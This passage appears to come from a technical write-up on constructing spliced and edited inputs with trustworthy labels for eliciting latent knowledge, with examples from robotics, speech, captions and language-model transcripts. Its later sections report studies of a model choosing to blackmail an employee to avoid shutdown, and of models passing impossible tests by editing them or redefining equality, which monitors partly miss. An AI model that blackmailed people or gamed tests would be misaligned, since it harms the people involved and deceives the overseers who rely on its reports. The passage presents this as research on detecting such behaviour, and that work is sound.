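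- Physical side effects: if a builder writes an object into a space that overlaps another, the physics engine may throw the two apart. An object placed slightly too high will drop and shake the shelf. The builder should let everything settle before the camera looks again, and wait equally long after a sham edit.

Twin rollouts make many of these leaks easy to find. Until the change should become visible, everything the observer receives should be identical in both branches, byte for byte. The predictor's input should differ only in the evidence the builder meant to provide, such as the trapdoor's number.

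Graphics can make this comparison harder. Bordes and colleagues rendered the videos for five scenes three times each and found small differences, caused by moving clouds and wind, that people easily miss but that can affect a model's score. A builder can switch off such effects while comparing the branches. When they are back on, they should vary the same way after a theft as after a sham edit.

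## Splicing recorded episodes and sensor streams

Nobody can save and reload the state of a real vault, but a builder can splice recordings of the vault, joining parts of them into one input. Every part shows something that really happened, and the builder knows where each came from.

There are several ways to do this:

- A cut in time joins recordings end to end. Footage of a quiet evening might run straight into footage of the next morning, leaving out a theft in between.
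- A channel swap takes one sensor's data from another recording, such as a quiet night's video with the floor sensor data from the night of a theft.
- A component swap exchanges one object or person within a scene. A builder might move a guard from Monday's log into Tuesday's and leave everything else alone.

A channel swap can combine recordings from a night when the diamond was safe and a night when it was gone, so the builder has to decide which night the input represents before writing the label. If footage from a quiet night replaces footage of a theft, the label comes from the night of the theft.

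### A microphone that keeps working after someone breaks it

In the online discussion of the report by Christiano and colleagues, John Maxwell suggested asking a predictor about sensors that aren't there. Researchers would repeatedly put a camera in a random place, record what it showed, and train the predictor on the recordings, along with three numbers for the camera's position and three for its orientation. The predictor could then estimate what a camera anywhere in the vault would show. Adding the type of sensor as an input would extend this to microphones and touch sensors. Using a written description of the sensor might extend it to sensors that nobody can build yet, such as a detector for microscopic robots. Tampering would then have to fool many more sensors to go unnoticed. Christiano doubted, however, that a predictor would make sensible predictions about a sensor it knew did not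 exist.

Real sensors also break. If a robot arm disables a microphone, a predictor trained on ordinary recordings should predict silence. But people want to know what a working microphone would have heard, and Maxwell proposed a splice that supplies the answer:

1. Put a microphone in a corner of the vault and turn it on.
2. Move a robot arm next to it.
3. Have the arm tamper with the microphone so that it can't pick up footsteps.
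4. Throw the microphone away and install a new one with identical specifications.
5. Have someone walk beneath the new microphone in full view of the camera.
6. Join the audio into one recording. Use the first microphone for steps 1 and 2, a "TAMPERING ACTIVE" signal for step 3, nothing for step 4, and the new microphone for step 5.
7. Train the predictor to produce this recording from the arm's movements and the camera footage, with step 4 cut out of the footage.

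Two hypotheses about the microphone now make different predictions.

| Part of the episode | Spliced target | If tampering can silence the microphone | If the microphone reports tampering and then works normally |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm approaches | Ordinary sound | Ordinary sound | Ordinary sound |
| The arm tampers | The signal | Whatever the damaged microphone records | The signal |
| Someone walks past | Footsteps | **Silence** | **Footsteps** |

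The first hypothesis has a higher loss because the target contains both the signal and the footsteps. Training should therefore favor a predictor that outputs what an intact microphone would have recorded.

The footsteps in the target come from the same walk that the camera filmed. This makes them much better evidence than audio from another night, which would have a different walk and background noise. The target is accurate as long as the new microphone records what the old one would have recorded from the same place.

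Maxwell did not report an experiment. The predictor could still fit the spliced data by learning that someone always replaces the microphone after the arm touches it, or that the audio is fine after a jump in the footage. Maxwell recognized that a model might learn about the doctoring itself. Making similar cuts in episodes without tampering would at least make the jump less informative.

He also suggested a version without the signal, using two microphones that differ only in whether the arm's trick works on them. The arm makes exactly the same movements on each, and the builder splices the recordings so that the target keeps the sound picked up by the microphone that resists the trick.

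### Exchanging parts that did not interact

Swapping components requires a rule for which parts of a scene can be exchanged. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) introduced one to give reinforcement learning agents more data. In its billiards example, any ball might hit any other during a game, but at a given moment most balls are rolling on their own.

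Suppose a builder wants to replace the blue ball in recording A with the blue ball from recording B. They copy the position and speed of B's ball at two consecutive time steps. The blue ball must not be interacting with anything during those steps in either recording. If another ball were hitting it in B, the spliced recording would show it swerving with nothing hitting it.

The blue ball must not interact with anything in the new combination either. If the blue ball from B and the red ball from A reach the same place at the same time, they should collide, but the splice would show them passing through each other. The algorithm checks both sources for interactions, makes the swap, then checks the result and discards it if it finds an interaction.

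Both recordings must also follow the same rules of motion. Pitis and colleagues give the example of two rooms, one with an icy floor. A person's movements don't affect the floor in either room, but someone sliding across the ice would look wrong if copied into the dry room. If the rules match and the copied part doesn't interact with its surroundings, it would have moved the same way in the new setting, so the spliced result could really have happened.

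If there are *n* recorded steps and *m* parts that never interact, there are *n* choices for each part, so there are *nᵐ* possible combinations. A hundred steps with three parts would give a million.

The check for interactions can be simple. For two simulated pushing tasks, Pitis and colleagues counted objects as independent if they were more than 10 centimeters apart. For other tasks, they trained a model to work out which objects were affecting which. In one, an agent moved shapes to target positions on a flat canvas. Using the model only to approve swaps helped the agent learn, but using it to predict new outcomes worked poorly. Telling whether two objects were interacting was apparently easier than calculating where they would go.

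In a version of the video game Pong, the parts were the ball and the two paddles. An agent trained on 25,000 recorded steps had a success rate of 13.2 percent, which rose to 43.8 percent when the researchers added an equal number of spliced steps. With 250,000 recorded steps, the same addition raised the rate from 78.2 to 85.0 percent. These gains show that the spliced steps helped training, but not that every one was correct.

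A theft is an interaction, so a builder can't make one by swapping a diamond out of a thief's hand. The builder has to move the hand and the diamond together as one part, but can put a recorded theft into many surroundings, with other guards or equipment in the background.

Pitis and colleagues also suggest that an agent's actions are generally independent of facts the agent doesn't know. A guard who doesn't know the diamond is a copy will walk the same round as if it were real, so a builder can move the guard's recorded round between the two cases. A guard who suspects something may behave differently, which would make the swap invalid.

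All of this requires separate records of each object's position and speed. With ordinary video, the builder would also have to cut the guard out of one set of frames and paste the guard into another.

### Playing successful robot videos backward

Robotics researchers train reward models, which score how well a robot is doing a task. Most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations, so the researchers splice recordings to get examples of failure. These examples show how well labels from cut-up recordings work in practice, but they are not divergent cases because the failures are usually visible.

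*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) plays part of a successful video backward, so that a robot that has just picked up a cup appears to drop it. Each frame keeps its progress label when the video reverses. In a 100-frame video, for example, frame 60 has a label of 0.60. If the video then runs backward for 20 frames, the labels fall from 0.59 to 0.40, and frames 61 to 100 are discarded. *ReWiND* also pairs videos with instructions for unrelated tasks and labels every frame of these pairs as zero progress.

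Without such examples, a reward model could learn to raise its score as time passes. It could also infer progress from the frame numbers, so the researchers gave it position information only for the first frame.

They tested whether the model could rank videos of failures, near successes and successes in the right order. The rank correlation with the correct order, where 1 is perfect, was 0.82 with reversed videos in training and 0.56 without them. In simulation, robots trained with the reward model reached a 79 percent success rate on new tasks, about twice that of the best alternative. On five tasks with real robot arms, an hour of practice raised the average success rate from 12 to 68 percent. In these real-robot tests, a person supplied an extra reward for success in addition to the model's rewards.

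The labels are accurate only if the demonstration makes steady progress. Frame 60 gets a label of 0.60 even if the robot has spent the last 20 frames hesitating. Reversal can also produce impossible events, such as spilled water flowing back into a glass. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is harmless because their reward model will never encounter such events in use. It would matter more when training a reporter, which could learn to treat reversed physics as a sign of failure.

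### Changing the instruction or stopping early

A video of a robot completing one task can also serve as an example of it failing at a different task. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) uses this to create failures without altering the footage. For example, its pipeline might pair a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot with the instruction to put the pepper on a shelf, which the robot has only partly done, or to clean the pot, which it has not done at all. The pipeline also creates failures by keeping the original instruction and cutting the video off early.

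Each example gets a score from 1 for no success to 5 for perfect completion. The builder's record shows that the instruction changed or the video ended early, but not whether the right score is 2 or 3. A vision-language model checks the scores, so they are partly a matter of judgment. People checked all 2,831 test examples.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of data and measured its average error on the five-point scale. RoboArena is the part of the test with robots' natural successes and failures, which people scored.

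| Training data | Error on the whole test | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| No shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| No shortened videos or changed instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

The constructed failures greatly reduced the error on the whole test but made almost no difference on natural failures. Lee and colleagues attribute the second result to RoboArena, which covers only one kind of robot and had enough training examples to learn from. But the failures in the rest of the test came from the same pipeline as those in training, so the overall improvement is probably larger than it would be on natural failures from other robots.

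Training a real robot with scores from the larger, 8-billion-parameter model raised its success rate from 5 to 50 percent at moving a toy monkey and from 10 to 80 percent at opening a drawer. Training with rewards from a person raised the rates to 75 and 90 percent.

### Failures that cutting cannot produce

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that altered successes can't faithfully represent the failures of a robot reacting to its own mistakes. For example, a robot that fumbles a cup may grab at it again and knock over something else, which a reversed success doesn't show. They compared three reward models, including ReWiND, with people's rankings of real attempts. The models agreed with people on 72 to 77 percent of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but on only 52 to 62 percent for using tools, where guessing would give 50. In one video, ReWiND's score kept rising while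 the robot spilled nuts beside a plate. Only ReWiND trained on reversed videos, so splicing alone can't explain the poor results.

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in a larger comparison. It tested 27 systems on real robot videos and found that frame-by-frame scores depended more on how far an attempt had gone than on the actual state of the task. RoboReward was good at judging finished attempts but the worst at detecting lost progress. This may be due to its training data, because shortened videos show unfinished tasks but never show the robot undoing its work.

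Later methods try to fill these gaps. World Value Models, which Liang and colleagues describe, reverses some stretches of video and repeats others, so that the labels can stay level when a robot stalls. Shortening videos and changing instructions never produce a new collision or missed grasp, so *DenseReward* (2026) generates new attempts that contain them. Real failures are still scarce. Only 480 of the 9,440 failures in a dataset used to fine-tune the reward model in *Robometer* (2026) came from real robots.

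*FailureGen* (2026) takes a robot's motion from a recorded failure, puts it into the setting of a successful episode, and has a video model generate what happens next. The same motion may not cause a failure in the new setting, so the labels come from what the generated video shows. In a preliminary test, a detector trained on real and generated videos found 33 of 36 failures, while one trained only on real videos found 28.

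### Speech that is partly fake

In speech, a splice can create a hidden fact that listeners may miss, namely which parts of a recording a person really said. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The PartialSpoof Database and Countermeasures for the Detection of Short Fake Speech*, mixed genuine recordings with synthetic or converted speech in the same person's voice. They built the database in five steps:

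1. Set all recordings to the same volume, and find the stretches of speech with three detection programs, keeping those that at least two agree on.
2. Choose a genuine stretch and a fake one of similar length from different recordings of the same speaker.
3. Replace one with the other, and overlap the sound waves where they match best in the silence around the speech.
4. Label each slice of the result as fake if any part of it is fake.
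5. Select recordings so that those with a little fake speech and those with a lot are equally common.

The labels come in six resolutions, from 20 to 640 milliseconds. In the training set, about 44 percent of 20-millisecond slices are labeled fake, compared with 74 percent of 640-millisecond slices, because a longer slice is more likely to include some fake speech.

An earlier study by the same group, *An Initial Investigation for Detecting Partially Spoofed Audio* (2021), found that detectors trained on completely fake recordings were much less reliable on partly fake ones, and that finding the fake stretches was harder than judging whole recordings. The later detector, trained on spliced speech, had an equal error rate of 0.77 percent on whole recordings, which means that its miss rate and false alarm rate were both 0.77 percent at the setting where the two are equal.

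However, every spliced recording in the database contains fake speech, and the genuine recordings have no splices, so a detector could do well partly by finding the joins. The sham edit here would be to splice genuine speech into other genuine recordings of the same speaker. The silences would need checking too, since they can also reveal fake speech. The researchers replaced speech without regard to its meaning, so the recordings are good for testing whether a detector can find fake speech, but they don't show what happens when someone changes a sentence to deceive a listener.

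### Real photographs with the wrong captions

A genuine news photograph and a genuine caption can mislead when paired. In *NewsCLIPpings*, Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021) built a large set of such pairs by matching captions with photographs from other stories. One method matched a caption about the 2011 tsunami in Japan with a photograph of flooding in New York.

They searched for photographs that matched the caption's text, came with a similar caption, showed the same person on another occasion, or showed a similar place. To avoid choosing a photograph of the right event, they required the two stories to be at least 30 days apart. They also required the captions to share no names, except when looking for another photograph of the same person.

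Each caption appears once with its own photograph and once with a wrong one, so the text alone can't reveal the answer. In the same-person set, each photograph also appears once with its own caption and once with a wrong one. In the mixed set, a model that saw only the photographs was right 52.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

This improved on an earlier dataset, whose builders had swapped names within news articles. In one test, a model given only the names was right 90 percent of the time about which of two articles matched a photograph. The original system had scored 93 percent using both the text and the photograph.

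Luo and colleagues also adjusted the pairs using CLIP, a model from OpenAI that scores how well a picture matches a text. In half the cases, the wrong photograph scored at least as well as the right one. Without using a search engine, people recognized 96.2 percent of the correct pairs but only 35.0 percent of the wrong ones.

All the workers misjudged the same 31 of the 100 wrong pairs in the test. The researchers estimated that 67 percent of these could be solved with more knowledge of the people and events. The rest may be impossible to recognize and so fail the knowability condition. A caption such as "The prime minister speaks to reporters" could fit hundreds of photographs, so a record that it was swapped doesn't prove it false.

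### What gives a join away

The signs of a splice depend on the medium.

| Medium | Signs of a join |
|---|---|
| Video cut in time | People or objects jump, and shadows or a clock on the wall suddenly change |
| Reversed video | Dropped objects rise, liquids flow back, and the robot retraces its exact path |
| Audio | A click, or a change in volume, echo, background hum or the rhythm of speech |
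| Sensor logs | Gaps in the timestamps, a jump in slow drift, or a counter that goes backward |
| Swapped components | Objects overlap, pass through each other or change course for no reason |
| Photograph and caption | The season, place or people don't match, although neither half shows any sign of editing |

Some mismatches between channels are deliberate, such as a thief's footsteps in the floor sensor data when the video comes from a quiet night. But if the microphone picks up rain while the windows in the video are dry, the predictor can recognize the splice without knowing anything about the theft. The builder should choose two nights with the same weather, lighting and equipment, so that the thief is the main difference.

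## Splicing the transcripts that language models read

A transcript is also a recording of an episode. It contains the user's messages, the model's replies and reasoning, and the results of any tools the model used, such as a sensor or a search engine. A language model normally generates its next reply from this text alone, so a builder can cut a transcript at any point, change a line, and let the model continue, as they would when reloading a simulator's saved state. Comparing the edited transcript with the original shows exactly what changed.

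Language models generate text partly at random, so one continuation is weak evidence of an edit's effect. The builder has to sample many continuations of both the original and the edited transcript.

### Three edits to one transcript

Suppose a model guards the vault. The user explains that the pressure plate reads about 60 millivolts with the diamond on it and about 0 without it, and asks the model to check. The plate reads 67. The model reasons that this is close to 60 and replies that the diamond is on the pedestal, which is true.

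| Edited part | Original text | Edited text | Question | Correct answer, original | Correct answer, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier reply | "The diamond is on the pedestal." | "The pedestal is empty." | Did you write your last reply? | Yes | **No** |
| Tool result | 67 millivolts | 7 millivolts | Is the diamond on the pedestal? | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning step | "67 is close to 60, so the diamond is there." | "67 is close to 0, so the diamond is gone." | Is the diamond on the pedestal? | Yes | Yes |

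In the first edit, the latent fact is who wrote the reply. The other two edits make the diamond seem to be gone, but it hasn't moved, so the correct answer stays the same. The model can still find that answer from the instructions and the reading after the reasoning edit, but after the tool edit it needs another clue in the transcript, such as a reading from a second plate.

For the last two edits, the builder should also delete everything after the changed line. Otherwise the model's old reply, based on the original text, would contradict the new text.

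### Putting a word in a model's mouth

A prefill is text that someone inserts into a model's reply. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models from Anthropic could recognize one. The prompt showed a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind. Lindsey then prefilled a random word, such as "bread," as the model's answer. The next message asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

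A model could work this out by rereading the sentence and judging that "bread" was an unlikely response, or by checking what it had been preparing to say before the word appeared. To find out which, Lindsey left the text alone and inserted a pattern representing a particular word into the model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. To get the pattern for "bread," Lindsey recorded the activations when the model was about to respond to a request to talk about bread, then subtracted the average activations for 100 other words.

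When Lindsey added this pattern to the activations for the sentence, Claude Opus 4.1 claimed that it had meant to say "bread" and made up a reason. Lindsey repeated the test with 50 random pairs of sentences and words and measured how often the model disowned the word:

- Adding the matching pattern before the inserted word made the model disown it significantly less often, but only at layers around the middle of the network.
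- Adding a pattern for some other word served as a control, and the matching pattern had a larger effect.
- Adding the matching pattern after the inserted word did not have a similar effect.

So the model was relying at least partly on its earlier activations. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 and weaker in many of the other models. Lindsey also reports a success rate of about 20 percent for these two models, but on a different test, in which they had to detect and name an injected concept without any inserted reply.

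The concept-injection test has had mixed results in other studies. *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models could detect an injection but often could not identify the concept. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials. *Introspection or entropy* attributes changes in the answers of 14 open models to how confidently they would have said yes or no without an injection.

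The result about inserted replies has better support. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to think of a food and describe it, but began its reply with "Haggis is." They then asked the model to report whether someone else had written the start of its answer. In five subject areas where such insertions were reliably detectable, it assigned a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 to "prefilled."

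As a language model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results that it can use later. The researchers replaced the stored results for the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis. The probability of "prefilled" fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. The researchers could also cause false alarms by making the stored results disagree with an answer the model had written itself.

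In all these experiments, the builder's record correctly shows who wrote the reply. When Opus 4.1 answers that "bread" was its own word, the answer is false, although it may match what the altered activations imply. Using a model's denials to check a label would therefore replace a reliable record with a less reliable one.

### Whether models notice an altered history

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied longer insertions. They wrote 1,527 questions about harmless preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games, and kept those that a model answered the same way in all seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer, or an earlier reply.

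The researchers measured detection (whether the model, when asked, identifies the text as not its own) and resistance (whether it avoids going along with the inserted opinion). Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, detected 9 to 35 percent of the insertions, depending on where they were. It never denied writing its own text. With the best prompts, it detected 95 percent of insertions into its reasoning.

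A model can detect an insertion without resisting it, or resist it without detecting it. The table gives the percentage of trials in which Opus 4.5 did only one of the two.

| Where the inserted text was | Detected but went along | Resisted but did not detect |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11 | 25 |
| Start of the answer | 28 | 12 |
| Earlier reply | 4 | 28 |

Whether a model resisted the inserted reasoning depended mainly on the opinion it expressed. All eight models in the comparison resisted far more often when the reasoning opposed their preference than when it supported it. Writing style mattered more for detection. When another model rephrased the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models detected it more often but were not consistently more likely to resist it. A model that returns to its usual opinion may therefore not have noticed the edit.

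The results were harder to interpret for transcripts of agents at work. Opus 4.5 disowned 88 percent of transcripts that attributed seriously harmful earlier actions to it. But the researchers had no examples of the model behaving that way, so they couldn't measure how often it would wrongly disown such a transcript when it was its own. On software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work.

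One clue came from the software, which added hidden formatting tags to messages from GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, when it reloaded saved conversations. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a reason for its answer, and removing them changed how often models denied writing the text. A sham edit would have exposed the problem by saving a model's genuine replies, reloading them with the same software, and checking whether the model still recognized them.

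Models rarely mention, unprompted, that a transcript has been edited. When Wang and colleagues replaced a reply in an ordinary conversation and asked the model to continue, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever objected, and they seldom did. But some of the same models could identify replaced replies when asked, so a model's silence is weak evidence that it missed the edit. This matters for safety tests, because a model that recognizes a false history may behave differently even if it doesn't mention the edit.

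### Changing a step of reasoning

A researcher can test whether a reasoning step affects the final answer by replacing that step with another. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared ways of doing this. In one scenario, a model facing shutdown can blackmail an employee by threatening to expose an affair. They took reasoning that had led to blackmail and inserted a sentence that might discourage blackmail, such as one expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern.

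Some sentences were off-policy, meaning the model would not plausibly have written them at that point. The researchers wrote some of these by hand, took some from a different model's reasoning, and took others from what the same model had written in another context.

The researchers obtained on-policy sentences by resampling. They kept the reasoning up to the chosen point, had the model write many possible next sentences, and selected those with the desired meaning.

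The off-policy sentences had little effect on how often the model chose blackmail, while the resampled ones had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating it. The pattern was similar in a second scenario about whistleblowing.

In the blackmail scenario, off-policy sentences had no visible effect on the text immediately after the insertion in 25 to 28 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent for resampled ones. But the model's plan shifted in that text about as often in both conditions, in 62 to 65 percent of cases with off-policy sentences and 67 percent with resampled ones. Since the final decisions differed much more between conditions, the model probably often returned to its old plan after an off-policy sentence. Macar and colleagues report that such sentences often read as out of place, and that the model ignored or soon overrode them.

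Text that a model did not write also changes how it continues. G. and Lindsey measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its predictions over more possible next words. Five models each had lower entropy when reading their own answers than when reading answers from the other four. A sentence written by a person can therefore change the model's behavior through both its content and its unfamiliarity. A probe trained on such text may also be less reliable on the model's own text.

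Resampling doesn't fully separate these influences. A sentence the model writes for a particular spot may express a more specific doubt than a handwritten one, so some of its larger effect could come from better content. A fairer comparison would match the sentences on specific content as well as general meaning.

Deleting a step is difficult too, because the model may write the same thing again a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues resampled each time this happened until the idea no longer reappeared. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the decision. Plans for carrying out the blackmail were harder to remove and affected the decision more.

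Whole stretches of reasoning can also carry a hidden influence from one transcript to another. The researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favored a wrong answer, and chose 40 pieces of reasoning that reached this answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved opening sentences from each piece into a transcript without the hint and had the model finish it 100 times. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The builder of the spliced transcript knows that a hint shaped the reasoning, even though the hint appears nowhere in the text.

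### Tests that contradict the instructions

A builder can also edit the files a model works with instead of the model's words. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave models programming tasks with tests that contradicted the instructions. Passing such a test, which would normally suggest that the program is correct, shows that the model violated the instructions.

For example, one task is to write a function that counts the numbers in a range that are divisible by a given number and have as many even digits as odd ones. For the range 10 to 20 and the divisor 3, the correct count is two (12 and 18). The edited test requires a count of three, so a correct function fails.

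A one-off edit changes a single expected result in a test. A conflicting edit keeps the original test and adds another that demands a different result for the same input. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the edits for tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems, and SWE-bench, a collection of bugs from real software projects.

The researchers told the models to follow the specification, to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to modify the tests. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in August 2025, still passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

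Some models changed the tests. Others wrote programs that recognized the test input, counted how many times the test had called them, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded.

Cheating rates depended heavily on the setup. On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time with a looser prompt and 1 percent with the strictest. On conflicting SWE-bench tasks, letting it hand a faulty task to a person reduced the rate from 54 to 9 percent. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the models also did worse on the original tasks. These results are for 2025 models under particular conditions, so they don't show how often a current model would cheat in ordinary work.

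The transcripts can also test monitors, which are models that look for cheating. Monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of the successful cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench tasks.

The label is reliable only if the edit creates a real contradiction. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues ran each edited test on the original fix and on the unfixed program, and discarded the edit if either passed. This removed 8.8 percent of the one-off edits and 3.4 percent of the conflicting ones. They could not run this check for LiveCodeBench because it had no standard solutions.

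Even this check can miss a legitimate way to pass. In one of the paper's examples, an error message has to match the name of a missing attribute in one test and the name of a property in the other. A message containing both names would pass and might be reasonable. The score also leaves out failed attempts to cheat, and a pass does not show that a model meant to deceive anyone.

### When to write an edit and when to resample

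Writing the spliced text by hand works well for parts of a transcript that the model would not have written, such as a user's message, a sensor reading or a test file. The edit still has to look like the text it replaces, but it doesn't have to match the model's writing style. Writing by hand also suits experiments on whether a model recognizes text it didn't write, because those experiments need text by another author.

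Resampling is better when the edit replaces the model's own reasoning or reply and the builder wants to see what the model does next. The builder should choose sentences by their meaning alone, because choosing them by how the episode ended would build the result into the data. The builder should then discard whatever followed those sentences and sample new continuations.

Resampling can take a lot of compute. If a model writes the wanted sentence once in 200 attempts, collecting 100 examples will take about 20,000. If it never writes the sentence, the builder may have to use an imitation. Wang and colleagues found that models were less likely to detect inserted text when its author had worked from examples of the models' own responses.

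The labels also differ. The correct answer to "Did you write this?" is no for a reply the builder wrote by hand and yes for one the model wrote during resampling, even though the builder picked it out of hundreds. The sampling record doesn't show whether a resampled sentence expresses doubt, which is a judgment about the sentence's meaning.

Often the builder can combine the two. To get a natural reply claiming that the pedestal is empty, they can change the plate's reading from 67 to 7 by hand and let the model write the rest. The builder still knows that the diamond is there, and the false claim is in the model's own words. But the false reading has to stay in the transcript. If the builder restores the 67 and keeps the reply, the reply is off-policy again, because the model would probably not have written it from that reading.

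## Checking that the label is true

The label on a constructed input can be false even if the builder kept a perfect record. The record shows what the builder did or requested, and the finished input may not match it. A mismatch is easy to miss in a divergent case, because nobody can see the true answer in the evidence.

### How a label goes wrong

Sometimes the edit fails. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) used an image generator to repaint the surroundings of birds, for example to turn land into water. A vision-language model classified the requested change as made in 92.5 percent of the Waterbirds test images. Among the images that passed all the checks, a separate background detector found the requested background in only 53 percent. Background labels taken from the requests would have been wrong for nearly half of those images.

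An edit can also change more than the builder wanted. *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to add glasses that also alters the person's hair and skin. Those changes may not affect the label, but redrawing the main object could. Alavi tested InstructPix2Pix, which edits a whole picture from a written instruction, and found that it altered the bird or car in 75 to 81 percent of images. The vision-language model still accepted many of these. Among the Waterbirds edits it accepted, 63.7 percent had an altered bird, which might no longer match the label. When Alavi allowed the generator to repaint only the area outside the object, none of the accepted edits had an altered object.

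In other cases, the edit removes an object but leaves its effects behind. *BeyondMasks* (2026) shows programs that erase an object from a video but leave its shadow, its reflection or the dust it kicked up. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) erased vehicles from driving footage and excluded scenes in which the red glare of the taillights remained, because the glare makes "no car ahead" a doubtful label. Physical effects on other objects are harder to erase. If a ball knocks over a bottle, removing the ball from the video should leave the bottle standing. To get video pairs that reflect this, *VOID* (2026) removes the object in a simulator and runs the scene again from the same starting conditions.

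Finally, the source material may already be mislabeled. The Waterbirds species list includes three landbirds among the waterbirds. Based on a copy of the list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026), they are probably the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee. All three names contain the letters "tern," so the error probably came from a program that searched the names for terns.

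Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, also found landbirds labeled as waterbirds, and background photographs that already had birds in them, so an image labeled "landbird" could show both kinds. After the team corrected the labels and removed those images, an ordinary classifier scored 80.8 percent on its worst group, compared with the 60.0 percent that Sagawa and colleagues had reported. The two teams trained their classifiers separately, so the corrections may not explain the whole difference.

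Many composites use images from ImageNet, which has similar problems. Experts who reviewed its wildlife photographs for *Bugs in the Data* (2022) judged 12.3 percent of the labels wrong. The kit fox is a species, but 92 percent of the images in the kit fox class show the young of other fox species, which people also call kits.

### Checking the finished input

In a simulator, the builder can read the answer from the state log. A real vault has no such log, but it may have sensors that the builder left out of the model's inputs, like the pressure plate and the chute counter on the design sheet. The builder can record their readings and compare them with the labels. If the label is "gone" but nothing passed through the chute, the builder should check that example. The readings have to stay hidden from the model, or a reporter could learn to read the plate instead of the predictor's internal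 state.

People can also check the finished input, as long as they don't know the intended label, since knowing it may make them more willing to believe that the edit worked. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked five language models to rewrite short texts so that the correct label would change, then had 90 participants choose labels for the results. For sentences from movie reviews, only 42 to 73 percent of the edits had reversed the verdict, depending on the model and the editing method.

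Divergent cases need two groups of annotators. If a glass copy has replaced the diamond, annotators who see only the camera footage will say the diamond is there. Their answer confirms that the case is misleading, but it is not evidence that the label is true. A second group should also see the hidden evidence, such as the command log or uncut footage. In a good fake-diamond case, the first group says the diamond is there and the second says it isn't.

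To find unwanted changes, a builder can compare the pixels outside the edited area. This doesn't work well for editors that redraw everything slightly. For those, *Causally Steered Diffusion for Automated Video Counterfactual Generation* (2025) has a vision-language model describe the original and edited frames, leaving out the attributes the edit could change, and then measures how similar the two descriptions are. This comparison can miss changes too small for the model to mention.

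Sham edits show how much of a measured change comes from the editing process. For a generative editor, a sham edit can run the whole process except the step that changes the attribute, as *Causal-Adapter* (2025) does. Alavi had the generator repaint the same region from a description of what was already there. The detector still registered a different kind of background in up to 23 percent of these images. It did so in 14 to 43 percent of the real edits, although some requests, such as adding a sailboat, did not require a new background. Some apparent successes may therefore be side effects of repainting.

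It takes less work to find these problems before making the full dataset. Alavi compared three editors on 200 images from each dataset, and the researchers studying driving had five people rate 100 clips before choosing a program to remove vehicles.

### Mistakes that the human simulator can copy

If a convincing fake fools the person writing the labels, training rewards the human simulator for making the same mistake. In an appendix on data errors, Christiano and colleagues point out that the human simulator can copy any systematic error, so the direct translator is guaranteed to match the simulator's loss only if the labels contain no such errors.

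In practice, training may tolerate a few. If something else about the training method favors the direct translator, a small number of bad labels won't outweigh it. Christiano and colleagues call the tolerable amount the margin of error and think it is hard to know whether imperfect data is a serious obstacle without some idea of its size. If 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, for instance, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be acceptable. They make four suggestions:

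- Penalize an answer only if a person is confident that an alternative is clearly better. The reporter then loses nothing by failing to copy people's arbitrary choices.
- Train another model to point out how a label might be wrong, and leave the case unlabeled if the person becomes unsure.
- Use training methods that need fewer examples, provided these methods do not themselves favor the human simulator.
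- Find the few examples that push the reporter toward human simulation, then label them again more carefully or discard them.

The last suggestion requires cases in which the two reporters disagree, so that developers can estimate how each training example affects the reporter's answers in those cases. Constructed cases of this kind would work if the builder has kept them out of training.

Christiano and colleagues consider data errors less fundamental than the problem of two reporters with equal loss, which remains even with perfect labels.

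### How many errors are too many

Divergent cases with correct labels count against the human simulator, and wrong labels that follow appearances count against the direct translator. We can work out which reporter matches more of the labels from three quantities:

- *d* is the share of all inputs that the builder planned as divergent cases.
- *x* is the share of these planned cases whose labels wrongly follow appearances.
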